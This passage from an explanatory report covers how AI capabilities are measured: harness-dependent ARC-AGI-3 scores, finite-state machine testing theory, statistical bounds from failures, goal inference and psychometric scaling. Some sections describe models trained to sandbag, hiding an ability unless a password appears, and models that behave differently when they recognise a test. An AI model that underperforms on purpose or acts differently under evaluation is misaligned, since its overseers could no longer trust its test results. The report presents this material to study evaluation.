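If every attempt fails, every r equals the average, so all the advantages are zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then learns nothing from the rewards about the problems it most needs to learn. They picked about twenty problems that a model solved only after many attempts or not at all, trained it on worked solutions from a teacher, and then continued with reinforcement learning. They did this in three rounds. Averaged over five models and three maths tests, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose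 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a newer result consistent with Yue and colleagues' findings. Reinforcement learning on the model Qwen3-14B raised the single-attempt score by 2.1 percentage points but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. Those pass@64 scores match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the whole drop might come from one problem.

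These experiments suggest that short runs of reinforcement learning without outside help mostly make a model more reliable, and that longer training or a few worked solutions can extend its abilities. Nearly all of the experiments used fairly small models that anyone can download. Companies train their largest models for much longer and on more varied tasks, so Yue and colleagues' result may not apply to those models.

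### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Players must work out the rules and the aim by trial and error, and their score depends on how many actions they need compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the test, published two results for OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

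The main difference was memory. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it saved. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also kept its earlier reasoning, and the software condensed long conversations so that Astra could reuse its previous work.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect found earlier in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again at every move. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the game's record once it passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI gains from higher scores, but ARC Prize confirmed in its own tests of Astra that these settings matter a great deal.

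In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) define the acting system as the model plus the harness, which makes the score a property of both. Harding and Sharadin would treat the harness as a background condition and credit the ability to the model. Their view seems better in this case. Nothing in ARC Prize's description suggests that the adapter contains information about the games, and Sol still scored only 38.3% with the same kind of help. A woman with severe amnesia who had to play from her own notes would probably also do badly, and her doctor would blame her memory before her reasoning. ARC Prize's human testers had no notebook, but they could remember what they had been thinking a moment before.

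ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same conditions, and because ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The first is a good reason for comparing models this way. The second makes sense if deciding what to write down is part of the intelligence ARC Prize wants to measure, but it means 62.7% is a combined score for playing and note-taking.

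A model's ability is harder to judge when tools do part of the work. In a third harness, Astra could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a maze solver and then added programs for the fights and the patrols. Astra deserves credit for writing these programs, since nobody supplied them, but an ordinary computer then did the searching. ARC Prize advises readers to treat these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

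Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* makes a similar claim for an older model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. With a harness that let it run programs and search a log of the game, Opus 5 reportedly scored 99.95%, against 30.16% on ARC Prize's leaderboard. The higher score is Strands Agents' own figure and covers 25 games, the same as the number of public games, so the two scores probably come from different sets of games.

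Such comparisons easily go wrong. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra's 99.9% circulated beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, including in TNW's own coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7%. That is still far higher than Sol's score, but it leaves much more of the test unsolved than 99.9% does.

### Revealing an ability or creating one

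An observer can tell fairly easily that Tolman's food and Owen's scanner removed an obstacle rather than supplying the capacity. Further training is harder to judge because it changes the model itself.

Suppose a model always answers questions in Finnish with English. An engineer trains it on fifty Finnish answers, and it then answers 5,000 other questions in fluent Finnish. Fifty answers cannot contain the vocabulary and grammar of a language, so the model must have had most of its Finnish already. If it had needed a million sentences, the training would probably have taught it Finnish. The engineer can check by training a similar model, which had no Finnish in its training data, on the same fifty answers. If that model becomes just as fluent, the first model's Finnish came from the fifty answers.

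Cai and colleagues' experiment is less clear-cut. Some sixty worked solutions cannot contain much of the mathematics in three tests, which suggests that most of it was already in the models. But the solutions also demonstrated useful habits, such as trying several approaches and checking for consistency, and a lot of reinforcement learning followed. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the training made models better at single steps but never showed them a chain of steps. The models could presumably already combine steps, and failed because they got too many of them wrong. Their success on five-step problems therefore combines an old ability, which training revealed, with a new one, which it created.

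Knowing how much training it takes to bring out an ability is often more useful than knowing whether the model already had it. If fifty examples and an afternoon's work are enough, anyone with a copy of the model can bring the ability out.

### Ability as a function of effort

Evaluators could avoid some of these disputes by reporting how a model's success changes with effort, instead of giving one number. Effort here includes the number of attempts, the amount of reasoning, the tools and any further training. Carro and colleagues recommend that evaluators describe most of these, including limits on tokens or queries. It would be better still to vary them and publish the results. ARC Prize did so for Astra, with its cost in each case:

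| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. More reasoning effort did not always raise the score or the cost. In the Standard harness, "low" scored below "none", and the maximum setting cost the least in both harnesses, perhaps because a player who understands a game finishes it sooner. Effort therefore has several dimensions, and an evaluator who varies only one may miss the change that matters most.

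With a report of this kind, readers also don't have to decide which of two models is better in general. In the earlier example with two problems, the trained model scores 45% and the base model 6% with one attempt, but with a hundred attempts the trained model scores 50% and the base model 93%. The trained model is the better choice for someone who needs a single answer she can trust, while the base model is better for someone with an automatic checker and plenty of computing time.

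A claim that a model cannot do something should report the largest effort anyone has made to get the model to do it. Failure in all of 128 attempts does not prove inability, because a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts on average would produce that result more than a quarter of the time.

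## What tests of inputs and outputs can prove

So far, this report has supported step 4 of the argument, that the same actions and results can come from different capacities, with examples such as bought exam answers and a horse that watched people's heads. Mathematicians have studied a simpler version of the problem, in which a tester can only feed inputs to a sealed machine and record its outputs. In this setting, they can prove which conclusions the tester can justifiably draw.

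Edward Moore of Bell Labs began this work in 1956 with *Gedanken-experiments* (thought experiments) *on Sequential Machines*. He compared the tester to a psychiatrist rather than a brain surgeon, because a psychiatrist learns about a patient by asking questions and noting the answers.

### Machines with hidden states

Moore studied finite-state machines. Such a machine has a fixed list of internal conditions, called states, and is always in exactly one of them. A table specifies, for each state and each input, how the machine responds and which state it moves to. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, use a turnstile as an example. In its familiar form it has two states:

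| State | Someone inserts a coin | Someone pushes the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | No response; becomes unlocked | Bar stays shut; remains locked |
| Unlocked | No response; remains unlocked | Bar turns; becomes locked |

Dropping in a coin unlocks a turnstile without visibly changing it, so a locked turnstile and an unlocked one look the same until somebody pushes. An unlocked turnstile that nobody has pushed is about the simplest example of an unused capacity.

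Two machines are behaviourally equivalent if they give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs. Suppose a second turnstile also records whether an odd or even number of people have passed through, but never displays it. It has four states instead of two, yet no series of coins and pushes can distinguish it from the first. A tester who has shown that a machine is equivalent to the turnstile in the table can predict everything it will do, but may still be wrong about its internal states.

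### Moore's theorems

Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, there is another machine that would have given the same outputs, although a further experiment could tell the two apart. For example, a tester might give a turnstile 1,000 inputs, each a coin or a push. A second turnstile with about 2,000 states could respond identically while counting its inputs, then jam open after the thousandth. Testing several copies at once doesn't help, because each copy only has to keep counting until the longest test ends.

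This supports scepticism less than it seems to, because a long enough test would expose any machine that behaves differently from the turnstile at some point. One more input might be enough to expose that particular rival. But the theorem means that no single finite test exposes all such machines, so the tester never knows from the outputs alone that she has tested for long enough.

She can know this if she has a limit on the number of states. Suppose she knows that the sealed machine has at most two states, two possible inputs (coin and push) and three possible responses (nothing, bar shut, bar turns). She can then list every machine it could be. The table has four boxes to fill, each with one of two next states and one of three responses, so there are 6⁴ = 1,296 possible tables. She picks two candidates that are not equivalent. By definition, some sequence of inputs makes them respond differently,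 and the sealed machine can match at most one of them. She tries that sequence, crosses out every candidate that does not fit, and picks another pair. The list is finite, so eventually all the remaining candidates are equivalent. (If she cannot restart the machine, she also has to keep track of which state each candidate would now be in.)

Yannakakis's *Testing, Optimization, and Games* gives two further conditions for identifying a machine. The machine must have no duplicate states, because tests cannot detect them, as the turnstile that tracks odd and even numbers illustrates. It must also be able to get from any state to any other. If a machine blows a fuse at the first wrong input, the tester will never find out how it would have responded to the others.

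This last condition is unnecessary if the tester can reliably restart the machine, because the tester can then always go back and take another route. People who test language models can usually do this by opening a new conversation.

A tester who can restart the machine can also work out how long her tests need to be. If two machines have at most m states each and are not equivalent, some sequence of at most 2m − 1 inputs reveals the difference. This limit comes from putting all the states of both machines in one group, then dividing them by their responses to one input, to two inputs, and so on. If a round splits no group, no later round will either, and 2m states allow at most 2m − 1 splits. For two-state machines, sequences of three inputs are long enough, and the tester can try all eight in 24 coins and pushes.

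But the guarantee depends on the limit on states being correct. Vaandrager and Melse give a set of five short tests, with 20 inputs in total, that exposes every faulty turnstile with at most three states. They also describe a faulty turnstile with five states that passes all five tests. It fails when two passengers in a row pay and walk through (coin, push, coin, push).

Moore also showed that an experiment can destroy the evidence it was meant to collect. Suppose a device starts in state A, B or C and has a red and a blue button. Red lights a lamp only in state A, blue lights it only in state B, and either button then sends the device to state A. If the tester has narrowed the starting state to two possibilities, she can choose a button that shows her which is right. But if all three are possible and she presses red and the lamp stays dark, the device started in B or C and is now in A, so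 she cannot find out which by testing it further. With two copies in the same starting state, she could press red on one and blue on the other. A tester can make as many copies of a language model as she likes, but she cannot question a child again as if the child had not just heard a hint.

### The combination lock

Knowing the number of states makes certainty possible, but reaching it may take too many inputs to be practical. Moore's example was a machine that works like a combination lock. Suppose one box has ten digit keys and prints 0 after every keystroke. A second box does the same, except that it prints 1 whenever the last eight digits typed form a certain code. A tester has one of the boxes and wants to know which.

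A run of L keystrokes contains at most L − 7 blocks of eight consecutive digits, each of which tries one code. There are 10⁸ possible codes, so an observer needs at least 100,000,007 keystrokes to be certain that a box which has only printed 0 is not a lock with an eight-digit code. This number is also enough, because some sequences of that length contain every code exactly once. At one keystroke a second, the test would take a little over three years. If the observer did not know the length of the code, she would then have to test nine-digit codes too.

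The lock needs only nine states to track how many digits of the code it has just received, from none to eight. Yannakakis gives the number of combinations to try as dⁿ⁻¹ for a lock with d keys and n states, which is 10⁸ here. When a tester compares a machine with a specification, each extra state the machine might have can also multiply the work by d.

A tester who stops early learns very little about which box she has. Suppose she starts out thinking the two boxes are equally likely and has no idea what the code might be. After a million different codes fail, she should still think there is a 49.7% chance that she has the lock.

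The test takes so long because the lock gives no sign of progress. If it clicked after each correct digit, she could find the digits one at a time, with at most ten guesses for each and eighty in total. Most human abilities are like the clicking lock. A student who can prove hard theorems can usually prove easy ones, follow someone else's proof and spot a bad step, so a few well-chosen questions can reveal her ability without testing her on every theorem. Intelligence in the broad sense is a general capacity, so it ought to show in response to a great many inputs, unlike the lock, which responds to only one code in a hundred million.

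A general capacity can still be hidden from a tester. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Someone guessing passwords would be in the same position as the tester with the box. But they found that training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the full ability without the password. Moore's tester is not allowed to do this, because training changes the machine and the tester may only press its keys.

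### Can a tester limit the number of states?

An engineer can sometimes count the states of a small device from its circuit diagram. For a sealed machine, Vaandrager and Melse see "typically no sensible way to bound" the number of states by anything small, because each additional yes-or-no variable can double it. A language model that always chooses its most probable next token is in principle a finite-state machine whose state is the text so far. With 100,000 possible tokens and room for 100,000 of them in the text, it could have about 10^500,000 states, a limit too large to be useful to a tester.

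Vaandrager and Melse propose a different assumption. The tester begins with the sequences of inputs that would reach each state of a correct machine, and assumes that any extra states in the machine being tested can be reached by adding at most k inputs to one of these sequences, where k is small. This allows for far more states than the usual methods do. In their example, a model of the part of the FreeBSD operating system that handles network connections has 55 states and 13 inputs. With k = 2, the assumption covers faulty versions with up to 9,309 states.

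The assumption suits accidental faults, which often turn up a step or two away from ordinary use. The combination lock violates it, since the state that prints 1 is eight keystrokes from the start. Someone would have to build an eight-digit code into a turnstile deliberately. So a tester relying on the assumption has to be fairly sure that nobody has hidden anything in the machine on purpose, and she cannot learn that from the inputs and outputs.

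### What a run of failures proves

A tester who cannot try everything can try a random sample. Suppose each trial succeeds with the same unknown probability p, the trials are independent, and none of n trials succeeds. The chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. If the true success rate were above this value, fewer than one run in twenty would contain no success. Statisticians therefore call 3/n an upper bound with 95% confidence. After 300 failures in a row the bound is 1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%. The same rule applies to mistakes: if a model answers 300 randomly chosen questions without an error, the bound on its error rate for such questions is also 1%.

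Estimating an event's rate as zero because it has never been observed can be dangerous. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with a seminal warning against this, and notes that the problem is common in clinical trials, where a drug may seem safe only because too few people have taken it.

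Random sampling is unlikely to find the combination lock's code. If a million random codes produce no 1, the tester can be 95% confident that at most about three codes in a million work. That is correct, since only one in a hundred million does, but someone who knows the code will see a 1 every time she enters it. The bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as those in the test. If a model fails on 300 questions from casual users, this sets no limit on how well it will do for an expert who knows how to ask.

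Trials also have to be independent, so counting every attempt as a trial can be misleading. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results reported by AI developers. An OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task. An Anthropic result was a count of tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and in a report on Google's Gemini the number of attempts allowed ranged from 5 to 30 depending on the task. None of these numbers can simply replace n in the formula. Suppose a model fails all 30 attempts at each of 20 hacking challenges. Treating them as 600 independent trials gives a bound of 0.5%. But attempts at the same challenge tend to fail for the same reason, and the tester probably wants to know how the model would do on new challenges. For that she has only 20 trials, which give a bound of about 14% on the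 share of new challenges the model would solve within 30 attempts.

A bare "0%" is worse still, because two successes in 500 attempts also round to 0%.

When harm is rare, a test that finds none may be almost worthless as evidence of safety. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) states this as a theorem about red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. For any limit on the number of trials, there is a harm rate below which finding no harm cannot be informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts are. Suppose a model does harm in one conversation in 100,000 and the testers can run only 1,000 conversations. They will see no harm 99% of the time, compared with 100% for a perfectly safe model. A broader definition of harm can help by making the event more common, but the testers are then measuring a different rate.

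Tests reveal even less about a model that behaves differently when it recognises them. If it adopts one policy for all tests, a thousand prompts may reveal little more than that policy.

A tester may also want to know how likely she is to meet a kind of failure she has not yet seen or even thought of. An estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Turing uses the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. If 12 kinds of failure have each appeared once in 3,000 sessions, the chance that the next session brings a new kind is roughly 12/3,000, or 0.4%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound on this chance that stays valid no matter when the tester decides to stop. The paper checks such bounds by simulating 1,000 rounds of testing, each with 3,000 sessions drawn at random from a collection of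 4,961. Because the whole collection is known, it can calculate the true chance of a new kind of failure exactly. A company releasing a new product has no such collection of its future users' sessions, so it has to assume that they will resemble the ones it tested.

### Losing badly and losing well

Someone who measures a machine's intelligence wants to know why the machine fails, as well as what it will do. Suppose a woman loses every game of chess she plays. She may be trying to win and playing badly, or she may be trying to lose and doing so expertly.

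Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even perfect knowledge of her behaviour would not settle the matter. They imagine an observer who knows her *policy* π, which is what she would do in every possible situation, including those that never arise. The observer wants to explain it by a goal R, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns goals into policies and includes all her skill and all her biases. An explanation fits if

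p(R) = π.

They prove that for any policy π and any goal, some planner produces π from that goal. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that ignores the goal and always produces π. So the observer can suppose the woman wants to win, to lose or to get as many knights as possible onto white squares, as long as he adjusts his estimate of her skill to match.

Scientists often handle this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity does not help here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and by that measure some of the simplest explanations are absurd. In one, the woman has no goals and just makes the moves she makes, rather like Block's lookup machine. In another, her only goal is to make exactly those moves, and she achieves it perfectly. Any explanation that fits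 must contain enough information to produce her policy, and these two add almost nothing to it. A sensible account of a real person has to add a great deal, such as how strongly each of her biases affects her and in which situations.

Nor does simplicity decide between wanting to win and wanting to lose. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with each goal what p would do with its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

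−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

Reversing both the goal and the planner leaves an agent's behaviour unchanged and adds only two minus signs to the program. A simple chess program shows how small these changes are. Suppose it scores each available move by how much the move helps it win, then plays the one with the highest score. An engineer can make it lose by reversing the scores or by making it play the lowest-scoring move. The first change looks like a new goal and the second like a perverse way of pursuing the old one, but the two programs make identical moves.

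Parts of this argument are less secure than the theorem. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and somebody could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are more complex, and support this with evidence about human biases.

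### How much this matters for measuring skill

The theorem is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what the woman values, but less of a problem for anyone who wants to know how well she can play, because both chess programs contain the same knowledge of which moves are good. Reliably finding the worst move takes skill. Psychologists use the same principle to catch people who fake memory loss. In a test of 100 questions with two options each, someone who remembers nothing should get about 50 right by guessing. The chance of guessing 25 or fewer correctly is about 1 in 3.5 million, so someone who scores that low almost certainly knows many of the answers.

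A cleverer faker would get 50 right. Likewise, if a grandmaster copied a real beginner's moves in every position, an observer could not tell the two apart by their moves alone. He might offer her a large prize for winning. If she then beats strong opponents, he knows that she can play well, whatever she wants. If she keeps losing, he can conclude that she can't play well only if he assumes that she wants the prize.

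The theorem is therefore mainly a problem for negative results. When Tolman and Honzik's rats suddenly made fewer errors, the researchers could learn from the drop without knowing what the rats wanted, because rats that took the right turns must have known something about the maze. If the errors had not dropped, the researchers would have needed to assume that hungry rats want food to conclude that these rats had learned little.

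Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a strong hand and has to call or fold against Bob, who is betting with great confidence. She calls. She may want money and have judged from the cards that she is probably ahead, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. An observer could learn more by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards. If she calls only when her hand is better, she presumably wants the money. But this inference assumes that she knows which hands beat which, so it replaces an assumption about her goal with one about her competence.

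Every successful reply to the theorem adds assumptions of this kind. A common one is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they make mistakes at random but choose better options more often than worse ones. Under this assumption, the woman who always finds the losing move must want to lose. That conclusion is right if she is an expert at losing, but wrong if she is a beginner who falls into the same trap every time because nobody has shown it to her. Owain Evans and colleagues therefore built particular biases into their models, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and inferred people's biases and preferences together.

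Later work has weakened the assumptions or made them more precise. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried having a program learn a person's planning habits from tasks where her goal is known, then use them to infer her goal in other tasks. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that an observer can recover the goal of a noisily rational agent, up to a constant, by watching it pursue the same goal in sufficiently different environments. Their proof assumes the kind of rationality that Armstrong and Mindermann leave open, so the two results don't conflict. Skalse and Abate (2024) found that even a slightly wrong model of how an agent plans can lead to a very wrong conclusion about its goal.

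Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Such assumptions may still be reasonable. An examiner who assumes that a student wants to pass can point to the fees she has paid and the evenings she has spent in the library. A sceptic could explain this evidence differently, but each new explanation would have to be stranger than the last, and the examiner need not take them all seriously.

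### Which assumptions can a tester justify?

Moore's negative theorem requires no special knowledge of the machine. The useful positive conclusions all require some, and the evidence for it often has to come from outside the test:

| Conclusion | What it assumes | When a tester can justify this |
|---|---|---|
| The machine always behaves as specified | A known limit on its states, and a restart or a way back to every state | It is a small device and she has its design |
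| It has no faults near ordinary use | A small limit on how far extra states lie from the usual ones | Nobody had a motive to hide anything |
| It succeeds in fewer than about 3/n of cases | Independent trials, drawn like the cases she cares about | She can sample at random from real use |
| It failed because it lacks the ability | It was trying, and nothing else prevented success | Success was rewarded, and she has ruled out other obstacles |

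Nobody can give a useful limit on the number of states in a human brain or a large language model, so tests cannot identify either one exactly. Random sampling is much more practical. If a company draws tasks at random from last month's requests, the bound holds for those requests with no assumptions about how the model works. The bound becomes less reliable as users find new tasks, and it may not hold at all against someone who searches for the one prompt in a million that makes the model fail.

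Suppose a tester draws 300 programming tasks at random from real requests and a model fails them all. She can be 95% confident that, with the same prompts and harness, it would solve fewer than about 1% of such tasks. This result doesn't show whether the model could solve them with better prompts, or whether it was trying. An examiner can often use what she knows about a person's life to support the assumption that they are trying. For a model, she needs other evidence, such as a test of whether its wrong answers change when the question does, or a round of further training that rewards success.

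## From test scores to a measured ability

Even if a tester is satisfied that a model was trying, she still has only a list of successes and failures. To measure ability from this list, she needs to know how ability affects the chance of success. It is hard to see how she could find that out without measuring ability first, a problem the makers of early thermometers also had with temperature.

### Checking a thermometer without a thermometer

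The philosopher Hasok Chang describes the difficulty in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Scientists cannot see temperature, so they infer it from something they can see, such as the height of a column of mercury, using a law that links the two. To test that law, they would have to compare heights with true temperatures, but they can only get temperatures from a thermometer. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, or measurement that relies on a law.

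The problem was practical, because different thermometers gave different readings. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, compares thermometers that all show 0°C in freezing water and 100°C in boiling water. When the mercury thermometer shows 50, an alcohol one shows 44 and a water one shows 26. In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to find out which was right by mixing hot and cold water. Equal amounts at 0°C and 100°C should give 50°C, so he could calculate the true temperature of each mixture and compare it with the readings. Mercury came closest. But he assumed that each degree of warming takes water the same amount of heat. John Dalton objected in 1808 that mixtures were of little use until somebody had settled whether this was true, and nobody could settle it without a thermometer.

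In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault made progress by testing whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other, since he could not tell whether any of them showed the true temperature. A type that failed this test could not be accurate. Mercury thermometers failed. When Regnault's air thermometer showed 350°C, one mercury thermometer showed 360.5°C and another, made of different glass, showed 354°C. Two air thermometers containing air at different densities never differed by more than 0.3°C at temperatures up to about 340°C. The test assumed almost nothing about heat except that an object cannot have two temperatures at once.

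Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* points out that this did not prove the air thermometer was correct. According to NYU, Regnault also did not establish that air expands evenly as it warms. Two types of thermometer could both pass his test and still disagree. Near 320°C, a thermometer filled with sulphuric acid gas read about 3°C lower than an air thermometer. If all thermometers containing this gas had agreed with one another, Regnault could not have used his test to choose between the gas and air.

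Psychologists can copy part of this method. They can give the same people two versions of an intelligence test and see whether the scores agree. If they don't, the test cannot be measuring anything very precisely. But similar tests may agree because they share an error. Two mercury thermometers made of the same glass would agree even if both read too high. Two vocabulary tests may both favour native speakers, and two programming benchmarks may both contain problems that a model saw in training.

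Very different tests are less likely to share an error, so agreement between them is better evidence. But they agree only loosely. People with large vocabularies tend to be better than average at rotating shapes in their heads, but there are many exceptions. Regnault would have rejected thermometers that agreed this loosely. A psychologist who keeps both tests has to explain why they disagree, perhaps by supposing that each measures a general ability and something else.

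### Ability minus difficulty

A percentage score depends on how hard the questions were, so 60% on one test may take more ability than 90% on another. In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed a law that separates the two. Each person has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty b, and the chance of success depends only on the difference:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. It rises to 73% if ability is one unit higher and to 88% if it is two units higher. It falls to 27% if ability is one unit lower and to 12% if it is two units lower.

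Suppose Clara's ability is 2 and David's is 1. On a question of difficulty 1, Clara has a 73% chance and David a 50% chance. On a question of difficulty 3, their chances are 27% and 12%. The gap between the percentages has changed, but the ratio of their odds has not. Clara's odds of success are about 2.7 times David's on both questions, and would be on any other. The reason is that the logarithm of a person's odds is θ − b, so the difficulty cancels when we compare two people:

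(θ_Clara − b) − (θ_David − b) = θ_Clara − θ_David.

A tester does not know the abilities or the difficulties beforehand, so she has a computer choose the values of both that make the actual answers most probable. Although both sets of values come from the same answers, she can still check the law in Regnault's way. She can estimate everyone's ability from the easy questions and again from the hard ones, and the two sets of estimates should agree apart from chance. In a multiple-choice test they may well disagree, because weak candidates who guess will get a quarter of the hardest questions right, while the law predicts almost none. If the check fails, she still has to work out whether the law, the questions or the assumption of a single ability is at fault.

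The same model can be used to calculate how precise a test is. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, puts candidates and questions on one scale of this kind for its English tests, in one case with 1,364 candidates. It calculates the standard error of an estimated ability as 1/√I, where I in the Rasch model is the sum of P(1 − P) over the questions and P is the candidate's probability of answering a question correctly. With 45 questions whose difficulty equals the candidate's ability, the error is 0.30 units. If the same questions are three units too easy for her, it is 0.70. EUROCONTROL's tests are most precise around the pass mark and less so above it, which is reasonable if the purpose is to decide who passes. *A benchmark is a sensor* likewise says that an AI benchmark with questions of similar difficulty distinguishes well between models near that level and hardly at all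 between others.

### Which parts of the scale are conventions?

Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would not change the predictions, because the differences would stay the same. So the zero is a convention, and Clara's score of 2 means nothing by itself. The size of the unit is also a convention, as it is for Celsius and Fahrenheit, because doubling every number and then halving each difference inside the formula gives the same predictions.

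Even the claim that two gaps are equal depends on a choice. Let A = e^θ and D = e^b. The Rasch model then becomes

P = A / (A + D).

Clara's ability is now 7.4 and David's is 2.7, while Emil's has gone from 0 to 1. On the old scale, Clara was as far above David as David was above Emil, but on the new one the first gap is almost three times the second. A person's chance of answering a given question correctly is the same on both scales, so no set of answers can be evidence for one scale over the other. Both scales also put people in the same order.

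In 1925, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone used a different method to fix distances. *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt* explains that he compared school years using questions that children in both years had answered, assuming that ability in each year follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. If 50% of ten-year-olds and 84% of eleven-year-olds pass the same question, and ability is equally spread out in both years, the older children are one standard deviation ahead on average. With a different shape of distribution, the same percentages would give a different distance.

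### One factor or thousands of elements

All this assumes there is a single ability to measure. The best-known argument for one comes from the psychologist Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. He suggested that every test draws on one general factor, g, and on a second factor specific to that test.

Suppose there are three tests, with scores adjusted so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The same goes for g. Then

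x₁ = 0.8g + e₁

x₂ = 0.6g + e₂

x₃ = 0.7g + e₃.

The numbers 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 are the tests' *loadings* on g. Each e is the part of a score specific to one test, and is unrelated to g and to the other two e's. The correlation between the first two tests is the average of x₁ × x₂ over everybody. Every term that contains an e averages to zero, which leaves 0.8 × 0.6 × (the average of g²). Since g has a variance of 1, the correlation is 0.48. Similarly, the first and third tests correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the second and third at 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

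In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that these correlations can arise without a general factor. Suppose the mind has 10,000 independent elements, each of which varies from person to person with a variance of 1. A test score is the sum of the elements that the test happens to use. The first test uses a random 6,400 of them (64%), the second 3,600 (36%) and the third 4,900 (49%). About 64% of the second test's elements will also be in the first, which makes 2,304. The covariance of two such sums is the number of elements they share, and the variance of each sum is the number of elements in it. So the correlations are

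r₁₂ = 2,304 / √(6,400 × 3,600) = 2,304 / 4,800 = 0.48

r₁₃ = 3,136 / √(6,400 × 4,900) = 3,136 / 5,600 = 0.56

r₂₃ = 1,764 / √(3,600 × 4,900) = 1,764 / 4,200 = 0.42.

These are exactly Spearman's numbers. The match is no accident, because the square roots of 64%, 36% and 49% are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7.

A psychologist who analysed Thomson's imaginary people would find a general factor, and in a sense she would be right, because the total of each person's 10,000 elements would correlate with the three tests at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, just as g does. But the total would be a summary, like a decathlete's points, and nothing in the person would correspond to it except the elements.

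Giving the same people more tests would not help us decide between Spearman's model and Thomson's. Three loadings can nearly always be chosen to fit the correlations among three tests, so Spearman's model needs a fourth test before it can really be checked. It could then fail, because four loadings would have to reproduce six correlations. But Thomson's model makes the same predictions as Spearman's however many tests there are, provided that each test draws its elements at random.

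An experiment could in principle do better at distinguishing Spearman's model from Thomson's. In Spearman's model, an illness that lowers g by one unit lowers the three scores by 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7. In Thomson's, an illness that damages a single element affects only the tests that use that element. A defender of Spearman could reply that the illness affected one of the e's and left g alone, so deciding between the models would take many such illnesses with a clear pattern in their effects.

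### A correct model with two sets of scores

Suppose Spearman was right, and we know the loadings exactly. Clara's three scores still do not determine her g, because the three equations contain four unknowns (g and the three e's). The best estimate is a weighted average that gives more weight to tests with higher loadings. The share of the variation in g that it captures is

R² = S / (1 + S), where S = 0.64/0.36 + 0.36/0.64 + 0.49/0.51 ≈ 3.30,

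or 0.767. The rest of g is a remainder that has no correlation with any of the tests.

This is worse than ordinary imprecision, because more than one set of g scores reproduces the test results perfectly. If we reverse the sign of the remainder in everybody's g and adjust the e's to match, the new scores satisfy the same equations with the same loadings. Yet the old and new versions of g correlate at only 0.767 − 0.233, or about 0.53. If the tests put Clara one standard deviation above average and her remainder is of typical size, one version gives her an IQ of about 122 and the other about 108, and no analysis of these three tests can show which version to prefer.

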